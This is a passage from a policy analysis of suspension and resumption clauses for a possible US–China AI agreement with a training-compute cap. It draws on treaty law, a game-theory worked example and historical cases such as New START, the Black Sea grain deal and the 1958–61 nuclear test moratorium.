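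During a suspension, Article 72 frees the parties from performing the suspended obligations towards each other, but the rest of their legal relationship continues. They must also refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty". The convention gives no examples. Under a compute cap, destroying inspectors' seals or records would probably count as obstruction. Training a model above the cap probably wouldn't, because the suspension has lifted the cap, but it could make the treaty much harder to resume than a broken seal would.

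China is a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the text as customary law.

#### Political commitments

These rules apply only to treaties, not to political commitments. Hollis (2020) points out a further difference in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, guidelines for the Organization of American States. After a treaty breach, the injured state may take *countermeasures*, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they are temporary, reversible and proportionate. A government whose partner drops a political commitment has no such right but rarely needs one, because its own promise was not legally binding either.

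It isn't always obvious whether an agreement between two governments is legally binding, and calling it a memorandum of understanding doesn't settle the question. The International Law Commission, a UN body that helps develop international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell. According to *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), the draft treats a sentence stating that an agreement is not binding as "normally sufficient" evidence of what the participants intended. Without such a sentence, lawyers have to infer the intention from all the evidence, including how the participants behaved afterwards.

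Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of their September 2026 terms on AI, which suggests that the terms are a political commitment. If so, neither government would have a legal duty to make it possible to resume them after a suspension. They could copy the rules of Articles 65 and 72 into their arrangement, but those rules would also be political promises.

### Why a short suspension can work better than a permanent one

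If monitoring were always accurate, two governments could deter cheating by threatening to end their cooperation permanently after any breach, and neither would ever have to carry out the threat. But if monitoring sometimes produces false alarms, one will eventually lead a government to carry out the threat and end an agreement that neither side has broken.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem among companies in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The companies in their model agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each can see the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean someone has cheated or customers are buying less. When the price falls below an agreed level, all the companies compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to their limits.

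In the model, the threat of a price war deters every company from cheating, so weak demand causes all the price wars. The companies know this but must fight each price war anyway. If they excused low prices whenever they thought no one had cheated, a company could cheat without being punished.

#### A worked example

This illustrative example applies the idea to an AI pause, using invented alarm rates. The payoffs come from Gan's pause: each country gets 2.5 points a period if both comply and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats alone gets 3.2. A point next period is worth 95 percent of a point now (a discount factor of 0.95). Monitoring raises a false alarm in 5 percent of periods when both countries comply, and an alarm in 50 percent when one cheats. After an alarm, both countries race for a fixed number of periods, starting with the next one, and then go back to complying.

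Let *v* be a country's discounted average payoff per period when both countries follow this rule. Let *S* be the discounted length of a suspension, which is 1 for one period and 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 for two. The racing payoff is 1.0, so a country loses *v* − 1 in each suspended period and *S*(*v* − 1) over the whole suspension.

Even if nobody cheats, there is a 5 percent chance after each period of compliance that a suspension will begin in the next one. The average payoff is therefore

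*v* = 2.5 − 0.95 × 0.05 × *S*(*v* − 1),

which gives

*v* = 1 + 1.5 / (1 + 0.0475*S*).

A country that cheats once gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 points. It also raises the chance of a suspension by 45 percentage points, from 5 to 50 percent. Its expected loss from this added risk is therefore 0.95 × 0.45 × *S*(*v* − 1), and the rule deters cheating if that loss is at least 0.7.

| Suspension after an alarm | *S* | Average payoff if both comply | Expected cost of cheating once | Deters cheating? |
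|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 1.00 | 2.43 | 0.61 | No |
| Two periods | 1.95 | 2.37 | 1.14 | Yes |
| Permanent | 20.00 | 1.77 | 6.58 | Yes |

A cheater loses slightly less from a one-period suspension than it gains by cheating, so one period is too short to deter it. Two periods are enough, and the countries then spend about one period in eleven under suspension. Their average payoff is about 2.37, close to the 2.5 they would get without false alarms. Ending cooperation permanently after the first alarm also deters cheating, but the penalty is more than nine times the gain from cheating. Because the first false alarm comes after twenty periods on average, the countries spend most of the future racing, and their average payoff falls to 1.77.

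Less reliable monitoring requires longer suspensions. If false alarms occurred in 20 percent of periods, a suspension would have to last three periods to deter cheating, and the average payoff would drop to 1.97. Unequal losses also require longer suspensions. If one country could restart its training quickly and therefore got 2.0 points during each suspended period instead of 1.0, a suspension would have to last at least five periods to deter it.

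The example also leaves out two features of AI that make suspension riskier. It treats each suspended period as equally harmful, with no effect on later periods, but a country that trains a much stronger model during a real suspension keeps it afterwards. A longer suspension might therefore benefit the country that expects to win the race. The example assumes, too, that both countries see every alarm. In practice, one government might act on secret intelligence, and the other might see only that its partner had suddenly stopped complying.

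Temporary punishment therefore suits agreements in which a single breach does limited damage. If a single breach gained a country more than 6.58 points, even the threat of ending the agreement permanently would not deter it.

### New START

#### How the inspections stopped

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021 for five years. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes to their forces and shared *telemetry*, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. They discussed problems in a joint commission.

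New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington replied that the treaty allowed such exemptions only for conditions at a particular site. It also said Russian inspectors could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

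Russia then cancelled a meeting of the joint commission and did not reschedule it within the 45 days the treaty allowed. When an American report found Russia in violation on both points, the Russian foreign ministry replied that concessions would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington changed its "hostile policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The dispute over inspections had by then become part of the dispute over the war in Ukraine.

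#### What each side stopped and kept

Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. A Russian law of 28 February allowed only the president to decide on a return, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*. The law set no date for a return and no condition that the United States could meet.

The United States responded in stages. In March it withheld its next data update, after Russia had refused to provide its own. On 1 June it announced the full set of countermeasures in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

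| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Promised to keep them until February 2026 | Promised to keep them |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped | Stopped |
| Notifications about the status of weapons | Stopped | Stopped |
| Telemetry | Stopped | Stopped |
| Warnings of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

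The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and said Russia still had to meet all its obligations. New START had no suspension clause, though either party could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Russia accused the United States of breaking the limits by improperly converting some launchers and bombers, and argued that American hostility had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the two countries signed the treaty. Those arguments resemble grounds in the Vienna Convention, but Article 65 would normally have required Russia to wait three months, and it put its suspension into law within a week of Putin's speech.

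The United States could have responded by suspending the treaty under Article 60. It took countermeasures instead, which let it stop sharing information while insisting that the treaty was still in force. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023) reported that the United States told Russia about the countermeasures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. This response was careful and proportionate, as a suspension procedure would require, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance.

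Lawfare argues that Russia suspended the treaty rather than leaving it because it hoped to change US policy on Ukraine by making its compliance depend on American concessions. Russia's statement about Washington's "hostile policy", made two weeks before the suspension, supports this reading. If it is correct, better rules on inspections would not have kept them going, because Russia would let them resume only if the US changed its policy on the war.

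#### Limits without verification

Both governments continued to say they were observing the limits, and the evidence suggests they mostly were. The State Department judged that Russia had not gone significantly above them in 2022, according to *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes*. The department was less certain in its report for 2024, saying that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted.

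The doubt was about warheads because the warhead limit is the hardest part of the treaty to check from a distance. Analysts can count missile silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. American inspectors used to check those at Russian bases. Without the inspectors, the United States could still have noticed a large build-up, but could no longer tell whether Russia was slightly below or above the limit.

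The limits lasted almost six years after inspections stopped during the pandemic, and almost three years after the suspension. One likely reason is that a few extra warheads would have made little difference between two countries that already had well over a thousand each. Small violations of a compute cap would matter more, so a cap would be unlikely to last three years without inspections.

#### The offer and the expiry

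In September 2025, Russia offered to keep the main limits, without verification, for a year after New START expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". His government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

On 4 February 2026, the day before New START expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it assumed that neither side had any remaining obligations. The Republic reported that this covered the "symmetrical declarations" in which both sides had promised to keep the treaty's limits. The next day, Trump opposed keeping the limits and said he wanted a better agreement that included China, an idea Beijing had already rejected, according to Associated Press (2026).

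The suspension also made it easier to argue against an extension. In an essay on 6 February, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wrote that Russia had in effect made New START unworkable in 2023, RFE/RL reported. His main concern was China's growing arsenal, so the treaty might well have expired even without the suspension. But because Russia had stopped the inspections, by 2026 it could offer only limits that Washington could not fully verify. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms control negotiator, thought an informal extension would be largely symbolic. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, he expected it to add only a "very small" degree of predictability.

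Little has replaced the treaty, and the statements made since fall far short of a limit on warheads. After contacts in Abu Dhabi in early February, the Kremlin said both sides had agreed to act responsibly and recognised the need to start talks soon. By 28 September the talks still had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump said on 19 October he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at the APEC summit, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported. When the three met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian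 state outlet Sputnik.

Some older and more modest agreements are still in force. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) cites one, a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is meant to prevent miscalculation and does not limit either arsenal. An AI incident channel would be more like these agreements than like New START.

### Two suspensions that ended worse

#### The inter-Korean military agreement

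North and South Korea signed a military agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018 to prevent clashes along their border. They stopped live-fire exercises in buffer zones on land and at sea, kept aircraft and drones away from the border, and each withdrew from eleven guard posts.

On 21 November 2023, North Korea launched a spy satellite. The next day, South Korea suspended the agreement's no-fly zones so that its aircraft could watch the border more closely. It said the suspension would last until the two sides had restored mutual trust, but gave no criteria for judging that. On 23 November, North Korea renounced the whole agreement and began putting troops and weapons back at its guard posts. In January 2024, it fired artillery into one of the sea buffer zones. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement on 4 June, after the North sent balloons full of rubbish across the border. President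 Lee Jae-myung, who took office in Seoul a year later, has promised to restore the agreement step by step.

A partial suspension therefore turned into a full collapse, with North Korea abandoning the agreement within a day. The suspension may not have caused the collapse. North Korea had already broken the agreement, for example by flying drones into the South in December 2022, and it had stopped answering the cross-border hotlines in April 2023. At the end of 2023, Kim Jong Un abandoned the goal of peaceful reunification and called the South a hostile state. He may have wanted to leave the agreement anyway and used the suspension as an excuse.

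Suspending the no-fly zones in particular probably made matters worse, because South Korea had much better surveillance aircraft and so gained from the suspension while the North lost. In Green and Porter's model, a suspension hurts everyone, which gives all the parties a reason to end it. North Korea also responded to the suspension of one clause by abandoning all of them, whereas the United States, after Russia stopped sharing information under New START, stopped sharing the same kinds of information but kept to the treaty's limits.

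#### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It limited how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the treaty's members agreed on an updated version in 1999. NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

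In July 2007, Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, and the suspension began that December. The treaty had no suspension clause, so Russia gave the 150 days' notice required for withdrawal from the treaty. Russia then stopped sending data and admitting inspectors. It also said it no longer had to observe the limits but had no plans for a large build-up. Under New START, by contrast, Russia suspended verification but promised to keep to the limits.

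NATO countries kept applying the treaty to Russia for almost four years, hoping to bring Russia back. They stopped sending Russia data in late 2011, after talks on reviving the treaty had failed. Russia attended the treaty's consultative group until March 2015. It formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, almost sixteen years after the suspension began, and NATO members announced that they would suspend the treaty.

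Russia's conditions for returning included NATO countries ratifying the updated treaty, the Baltic states joining it, and the removal of special limits on Russian forces near its northern and southern borders. Meeting these conditions required other governments to settle disputes that had caused the suspension, and Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 made that harder. Since the suspension had no end date, Russia never had to choose between returning and leaving.

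| | New START | Inter-Korean agreement | Conventional forces treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended at first | Verification | No-fly zones | All of Russia's obligations |
| Condition for return | The Russian president's decision | Restored mutual trust | Several concessions by other states |
| Other side's response | Matching countermeasures | Full renunciation within a day | Continued performance for almost four years |
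| End of the suspension | Expiry after almost three years | Still suspended | Withdrawal after almost sixteen years |

The three cases may not be typical. They are well known partly because they failed, and Russia was the suspending party in two of them. Suspended arrangements can also resume, as the US–China military channels did after about twenty months. None of the three agreements included a procedure for suspension, so they cannot show whether a good one would have changed the outcome.

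### A suspension clause for AI

Suppose the United States and China have an AI agreement that includes an incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a cap on training compute that inspectors check. American analysts then see signs of an undeclared training run in China. A suspension clause should set out for both governments what may happen next.

#### Stated grounds

The clause could require a government to give written notice before suspending any part of the agreement. The notice would name the event, the obligation the government believes the other side has broken, and the parts it intends to suspend. Articles 60 and 65 provide a legal model for this, and Green and Porter give a reason for it, since temporary punishment works only if both sides can tell why it started. The notice would not have to reveal every source, but it would need enough detail for China to show that the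 chips were serving customers, if they were.

An agreement could also limit the grounds for suspension to matters it covers, so that a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan would not qualify. This is an inference, and the cases give little reason to expect governments to comply. Russia tied its suspension of New START to the war in Ukraine, and South Korea suspended the no-fly zones in response to a satellite launch that its agreement with North Korea did not cover. The rule might still help a little, because a government that ignored it would have to either invent a breach or admit to using AI safety as leverage.

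#### Separable parts

New START provides good evidence that some parts of an agreement can continue while others stop. The Korean agreement shows that the remaining parts may stop too, especially if one side answers a partial suspension by abandoning everything. The clause could therefore limit the response to equivalent measures, as the law on countermeasures does. If Washington stopped sharing testing methods, for instance, Beijing could stop sharing its own but would have to keep answering the incident channel. No case shows whether such a rule would restrain an angry government.

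An AI agreement should also keep inspections going for as long as possible, even if governments suspend the compute cap, so that each can see how far the other has exceeded it. The superpowers dropped verification and kept the limits, which was tolerable for large nuclear arsenals but would be dangerous for a compute cap. If one side blocked inspections, the other could suspend the cap too after a short delay, perhaps thirty days, so that it would not have to rely on a promise it could not check. Suspending the cap before inspections is an inference from the difference between warheads and training runs.

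It would be better still to avoid suspending the cap as the first punishment, because nobody can undo the training done during a suspension. If Washington were sending China chips in instalments in return for compliance, it could withhold the next instalment instead, and both countries would still be under the cap. But China would need something comparable to withhold.

#### A time limit

Each suspension could last sixty days and be renewed once, with a new notice and new reasons. After that, the suspended obligations would resume unless a government formally withdrew. These numbers are suggestions. As the worked example shows, a suspension that is too short will not deter cheating, while a very long one needlessly interrupts cooperation after a false alarm.

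Open-ended suspensions of the conventional forces treaty and New START ended in withdrawal and expiry respectively, which is consistent with the case for a time limit but doesn't prove it. If a deadline had forced Russia to choose in 2008, it might have withdrawn then, and the other members would have lost even the years of contact in the consultative group. A time limit makes gradual disengagement harder, but it can also turn a long dispute into a formal exit. That risk may be worth taking for a training cap, since each side needs to know whether the other is still bound by it. An incident channel could have a longer limit, because an unused channel does less harm than uncertainty about a cap.

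#### A channel that stays open

The two governments could put the incident channel in a separate document, so that suspending the rest of the arrangement would not affect it. The cases support this fairly well. American and Russian warnings of missile launches continued after 2023 partly because a separate agreement covered them. In Korea, by contrast, the hotlines had already been silent for seven months when the South suspended the no-fly zones, so the two militaries had no easy way to limit the damage.

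Keeping a communication channel open does not guarantee that a state will return to an agreement it has suspended. Russia attended meetings on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe for more than seven years after suspending it, and the treaty still collapsed. But contact can prevent accidents during a suspension even if it doesn't resolve the dispute.

#### A named condition for return

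The suspending government should specify in its notice what would end the suspension before the time limit. In the example, Washington might ask for an inspection of the suspected site and for its power records from the previous three months. China could provide both without conceding anything on another subject, and both sides could tell whether it had done so, which they could not with a condition such as "restored trust" or "a change of policy".

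The three cases support this only by showing what bad conditions look like. Russia's long list of demands on conventional forces also shows that a specific condition is useless if the other side will not accept it. Limiting the condition to the breach named in the notice might prevent that problem, but this is also an inference.

#### A delay before companies resume

Nuclear agreements offer little guidance on how a suspension would affect private companies. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) lists companies' larger role in AI among the limits of the comparison. If a suspension lifted the cap at once, several companies might begin large training runs before diplomats had finished checking the alarm, and those companies would then lobby against stopping the runs.

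A delay of two weeks between the notice and the first permitted run would give the other side time to explain a false alarm. Both governments would have to pass the rule on to their companies before any dispute began. The delay would also give a government that really was cheating two more weeks' head start, so it makes sense only if the response window is much longer than two weeks.

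## Restarting after a suspension

A suspension clause can set a date for obligations to resume, but it can't make two governments want to resume them. When a government returns, it has to expect to gain more from the agreement than from staying out, whatever it expected when it signed. The dispute that caused the suspension also has to end in a way that both governments can defend at home. The old terms must still suit the circumstances, or the parties must be able to agree on new ones.

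### A return within four days

On 22 July 2022, five months into their war, Russia and Ukraine accepted the Black Sea Grain Initiative, which let merchant ships carry grain from three Ukrainian ports through an agreed corridor. Under the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, officials from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN ran a joint centre in Istanbul, and mixed teams inspected every ship for unauthorised cargo. The deal lasted 120 days and could be extended automatically for the same period unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change the deal. Russia signed a separate memorandum with the UN meant to help its own food and fertiliser exports.

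On 29 October, drones attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Russia suspended its participation in the grain deal, saying Ukraine had launched the attack from a civilian ship in the grain corridor. Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, replied that no ships had been in the corridor that night, according to UN News' *Security Council debates Russia's decision to suspend participation* (2022).

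The United Nations (2022) announced the next day that Russia had stopped taking part in inspections but had said it would continue talking to the UN and Turkey and help remotely with urgent decisions. Euromaidan Press' *Grain transport deal still in force despite Russian statements* (2022) reported Griffiths' argument that the deal was still in force because Russia had suspended only its own participation. But Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that nobody could carry out the deal without Russia.

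Turkey, Ukraine and the UN tried to continue without Russia. Turkey and the UN planned to send out ten inspection teams on 31 October, and with Ukraine they approved sixteen sailings for that day. They told the Russian delegation about the sailings in advance and promised to share the inspection reports with it. If Russia came back, it would therefore have a full record of the sailings and inspections it had missed.

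Russia returned to the deal on 2 November, saying that it had received written guarantees from Ukraine. *Russia's statement on resuming participation in Black Sea grain deal* (The Business Standard, 2022) quotes one of them, a pledge to use the corridor only as the deal and its rules allowed. Ukraine had already promised this in July, so the guarantee required almost nothing new of Ukraine, but it let Moscow claim that it had won something.

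In *Russia returns to the grain deal* (2022), the Warsaw research centre OSW says it thinks the decision to keep ships sailing was probably among the most effective steps in bringing Russia back. It argues that Russia could have stopped the ships only by attacking them, which might have led to a conflict with Turkey and angered countries that needed the grain. Prokopenko's *Russia’s Return to Grain Deal Is a Sign of Turkey’s Growing Influence* (2022) gives more weight to Turkey's economic leverage over Russia. Trade between the two had doubled in a year, to $47 billion over nine months, and Russia depended on Turkey for technology it could no longer buy elsewhere.

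But the ships might not have sailed for long without Russia. Turkey, Ukraine and the UN planned no sailings for 2 November, and S&P Global (2022) reported that marine insurers had stopped offering new war cover. A United Nations (2022) update called the work without Russia "a temporary and extraordinary measure". Both sides therefore had reason to end the break quickly, Russia because its absence had not stopped the exports, and the others because they had no lasting substitute for its promise not to attack.

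#### Why the second break was final

The initiative's short term gave Russia regular chances to bargain. Russia accepted a full 120-day renewal in November 2022 but only 60 days the following March. In May 2023 it agreed to another 60 days, mainly because Turkey asked, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on renewing the Black Sea Initiative* (2023). The United Nations (2023) reported that 33 ships left the Ukrainian ports that month, half as many as in April, and that Russia had said it would limit registrations for one of the three ports.

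On 17 July 2023 Russia objected to another renewal of the Black Sea grain deal, withdrew its safety guarantees and disbanded the Istanbul centre. Its letter used the word "terminated", according to Ukrinform's *Russia withdraws security guarantees for grain corridor by leaving agreement*. But the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia would return "immediately" once the other side met its terms, Maritime Professional's *Russia Refuses to Renew Black Sea Grain Deal* reported.

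Those terms were much harder to meet than the ones in October. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023), Russia complained that its agricultural bank was still cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, and listed problems with insurance, spare parts and frozen accounts. Ukraine could write a letter about its use of the corridor, but Western governments and companies controlled the sanctions and the banking. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, offered a plan to reconnect a subsidiary of the bank (*The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative*, 2023). Russia called the plan unworkable.

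Turkey still wanted the deal and traded heavily with Russia when Russia left the second time, so Turkey's influence cannot fully explain Russia's return in 2022. The renewal clause also made the second exit easier, because Russia only had to object on the right date.

Within days, Russian missiles hit the ports and reportedly destroyed about 60,000 tons of grain bound for China, Harland writes in *Russia-Ukraine grain deals*. In August Ukraine opened its own shipping route close to the western coast of the Black Sea. As that route grew, Ukraine had less reason to make concessions for the old one, and the deal never restarted.

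### A test halt that came back as a treaty

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 had no joint text. In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The year would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped.

Each government later restated its promise in its own words. In August 1959 the Soviet Union pledged not to test unless the Western powers did. That December President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said he would announce any test programme first. There were no inspections. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

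On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing Western threats and the French tests. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest ever tested. President John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet tests continued, and the United States resumed testing underground on 15 September. It did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test.

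#### Did one side prepare while the other stood still?

Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of secretly preparing to resume testing and said in March 1962 that Americans knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The accusation of secret preparations is well founded. Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume, more than seven weeks before the first explosion, while his diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the largest bomb, objected at that meeting and later described it in his memoirs. The Soviet Union could not have tested so many devices so quickly without much earlier design work.

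But the United States had also continued to design weapons during the suspension, and Los Alamos had run small experiments that used conventional explosives to compress nuclear material with almost no nuclear yield. The country was ready to test underground within two weeks. It was much less ready to test in the atmosphere, because its Pacific test organisation had run down. Part of the delay in atmospheric testing was Kennedy's choice, since he hesitated for months before approving the tests.

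The Soviet Union therefore gained a limited head start without clearly breaking its word, because the promises covered explosions but not design or preparation. A pause in AI training would have the same gap if it covered only the training runs. A side that planned to resume could use that gap to prepare while the other side planned for the pause to continue.

#### What returned in 1963

The parties never restored the moratorium. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year, and in October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. On 5 August 1963, about 23 months after the Soviet tests resumed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

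The test-ban talks had no neutral mediator with Turkey's influence. Macmillan pressed for a ban, but Britain was one of the parties. Negotiations continued through most of the break, first among the three powers in Geneva and then in a committee of eighteen countries. The new treaty was also easier to accept than the old moratorium because both superpowers had just run large test series and could continue developing weapons underground.

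The memory of 1961 affected the terms on which Washington joined. To win over the Senate and his military chiefs, Kennedy promised to keep the laboratories strong, continue testing underground, improve detection and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. A government whose rival once gained a head start will probably demand similar safeguards before it returns to an AI limit. Those safeguards would make it less afraid of another breakdown but would also make leaving easier.

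### A partial return in the Arctic

The Arctic Council brings together Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden, the United States and six Indigenous organisations. It works on pollution, wildlife, shipping and emergencies, but not military security. Russia held the rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven states announced they were pausing participation in all meetings.

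In June 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia resumed projects that did not involve Russia, about half of the council's work. They could do this because all eight governments had approved the projects in 2021. But the council decides by consensus, so the seven could not approve a new programme without Russia.

Norway took over the chair in May 2023 and negotiated a gradual return. That August, almost eighteen months after the pause began, all eight states agreed that the working groups could take decisions in writing. The groups began meeting online again in early 2024. Around the same time, Russia stopped paying its annual contribution and said it would not pay again until the council's full work resumed.

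When Denmark took over the chair of the Arctic Council in May 2025, the eight member states and the Indigenous organisations issued a joint statement. Experts were working together again, mostly online, but the council had not resumed its regular political meetings with Russia. Denmark's term runs until 2027.

This return required very little trust, because scientists could exchange data on sea ice without their ministers meeting, and neither side gained a military advantage from it. That also limits the case's value as evidence, since the council restricted nothing that Russia or the other members wanted to do. Three binding agreements that the eight states had negotiated through the council, on rescue, oil spills and scientific access, remained in force throughout.

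The last row of the table shows how much computing power would grow over a break of the same length if it doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes.

| | Grain deal, 2022 | Nuclear test moratorium | Arctic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of break | Four days | About 23 months | Three months for projects without Russia, almost eighteen for the first agreed work with it |
| Cause | An attack on the Russian fleet | Soviet tests during the Berlin crisis | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
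| Mediator | Turkey and the UN | None, though Britain pressed for a ban | Norway, as chair |
| What kept working | The joint centre, inspections and some sailings | Negotiations | Three binding agreements, then some projects |
| What returned | The same deal | A narrower but binding treaty | Technical work |
| Growth in compute over such a break | 1.5 percent | 14-fold | 8-fold |

Of the three cases, the grain deal returned fastest and was the only one to resume on unchanged terms. After four days, the same ships were still waiting for the same corridor, so nobody had to renegotiate anything. Three cases cannot prove that speed was the reason, since the grain deal also had the strongest mediator and the easiest demand to satisfy. The deal never returned after its second break, which began with a formal termination.

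An AI agreement would probably lack a mediator like Turkey. China Focus cites Singapore, which hosted an international conference on AI safety research in 2025, as evidence that third countries can host talks acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. But Singapore has no comparable economic hold over either government, and it could not keep a limit on American and Chinese AI training in force while either country was absent.

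### What changes while an AI limit is suspended

The US–China talks on AI could return in 2026 after a long lapse partly because they had never restricted anything, so there was no old limit to revise. A suspended cap on training would leave one. Suppose that countries A and B agree that no single training run may use more than 100 units of computing. After a disputed alarm, they suspend the cap for nine months, and each country's total computing power doubles every six months. Each would end the suspension with 2^(9/6), or about 2.8, times its initial computing power. If the doubling time were a year, the figure would be 1.7, and if it were three months, it would be 8.

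This growth makes the old cap harder to enforce. If a 100-unit run used to take 5 percent of a country's chips for three months, it now takes only about 1.8 percent. Inspectors who could once leave 5 percent of the chips unaccounted for could now leave only about 1.8 percent and still give the same assurance.

Developers also learn better methods during a suspension, and they keep that knowledge when the agreement restarts. Suppose these methods double what developers get from each unit of computing every year. After nine months, a 100-unit run would produce a model that would previously have taken 168 units. Restoring the old 100-unit cap would therefore allow more capable models than before. To restore the old limit on capability, the two countries would have to lower the cap to about 59 units.

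Finally, each side may have trained models that the cap would have forbidden. Suppose A has trained one with 250 units and B one with 150, and neither can prove it has deleted every copy.

### Three ways to reset the limit

#### Restoring the old limit

The simplest remedy is to return to 100 units. The parties have already negotiated that number, and nobody has to measure what happened during the break. Returning to it also prevents a government that wanted a higher cap from getting one by provoking a suspension.

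In this example, though, restoring the old limit would favour A. A could keep using its 250-unit model, and B could not legally train anything to match it. A would gladly accept those terms, but B would probably refuse. If A expected the old limit to return, it would also have a strong reason to train as much as it could before then, because the limit would protect its lead.

These problems are much smaller after a short suspension. Computing power would grow by only about 5 percent in two weeks, and neither country would have time to start and finish a very large training run. Even after 60 days, the growth would be about 26 percent. Restoring the old limit is therefore a sensible default for suspensions of a few weeks, as it was for the grain deal.

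#### Setting a new baseline

After nine months, the parties could instead declare their chips, data centres and largest completed runs, and then set a new cap. A cap of 250 units would let B catch up with A's best model, so the suspension would have given A only a temporary lead. But both countries could then own a model two and a half times the old limit. A cap that followed the growth in computing power would be higher still, at about 283 units, and would permit larger runs than either country had attempted.

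The main weakness is that each side can influence the baseline. A government that expects its largest run to determine the cap has reason to start a larger one. Something similar happened before the nuclear test moratorium, when the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before 31 October 1958 and the Soviet Union also tested heavily that month. The AI agreement could reduce this temptation by fixing the counting date in advance, for example as the day either side first proposes to resume. A run finished after that date would not raise the cap, though the developer would still have the model.

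Declarations would also be hard to check after the fact. A country could hide chips for later use, or exaggerate its largest run to get a higher cap. If inspectors had stayed during the suspension, they could compare the declarations with their own records. Otherwise they would have to reconstruct nine months of activity from logs that the inspected country controlled.

Both sides would need to define the terms in their declarations the same way. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has produced a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, last updated in January 2026, according to China Focus. The glossary could save officials some time, but they would still have to agree on narrower questions, such as when two linked training runs count as one.

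A higher cap would not restore the response time lost to growth in computing power, and better models could shorten it further by speeding up research. In Gan's scenario, with the same amount of computing, research is ten times as fast with the strongest models as with the first models that can automate machine learning engineering. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster under the new cap than under the old one.

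#### Resuming incident warnings first

The two governments could also start with warnings about dangerous incidents and leave the cap for later, much as the Arctic states began with projects and written decisions. Warnings do not depend on how many chips either side has or how large its best model is, so officials could resume them on the first day. They would also be useful then, because developers who rushed to train new models during the suspension might have had less time to test them.

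The danger is that the governments would stop there. The Arctic Council had still not fully resumed its work more than three years after the pause, and its members could tolerate that. But A and B would double their computing power again with every further six months without a cap. If they exchanged only warnings for six months after the nine-month break, each would have about 5.7 times the computing power it had when the suspension began, and any baseline from the start of those six months would be out of date.

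#### Combining them

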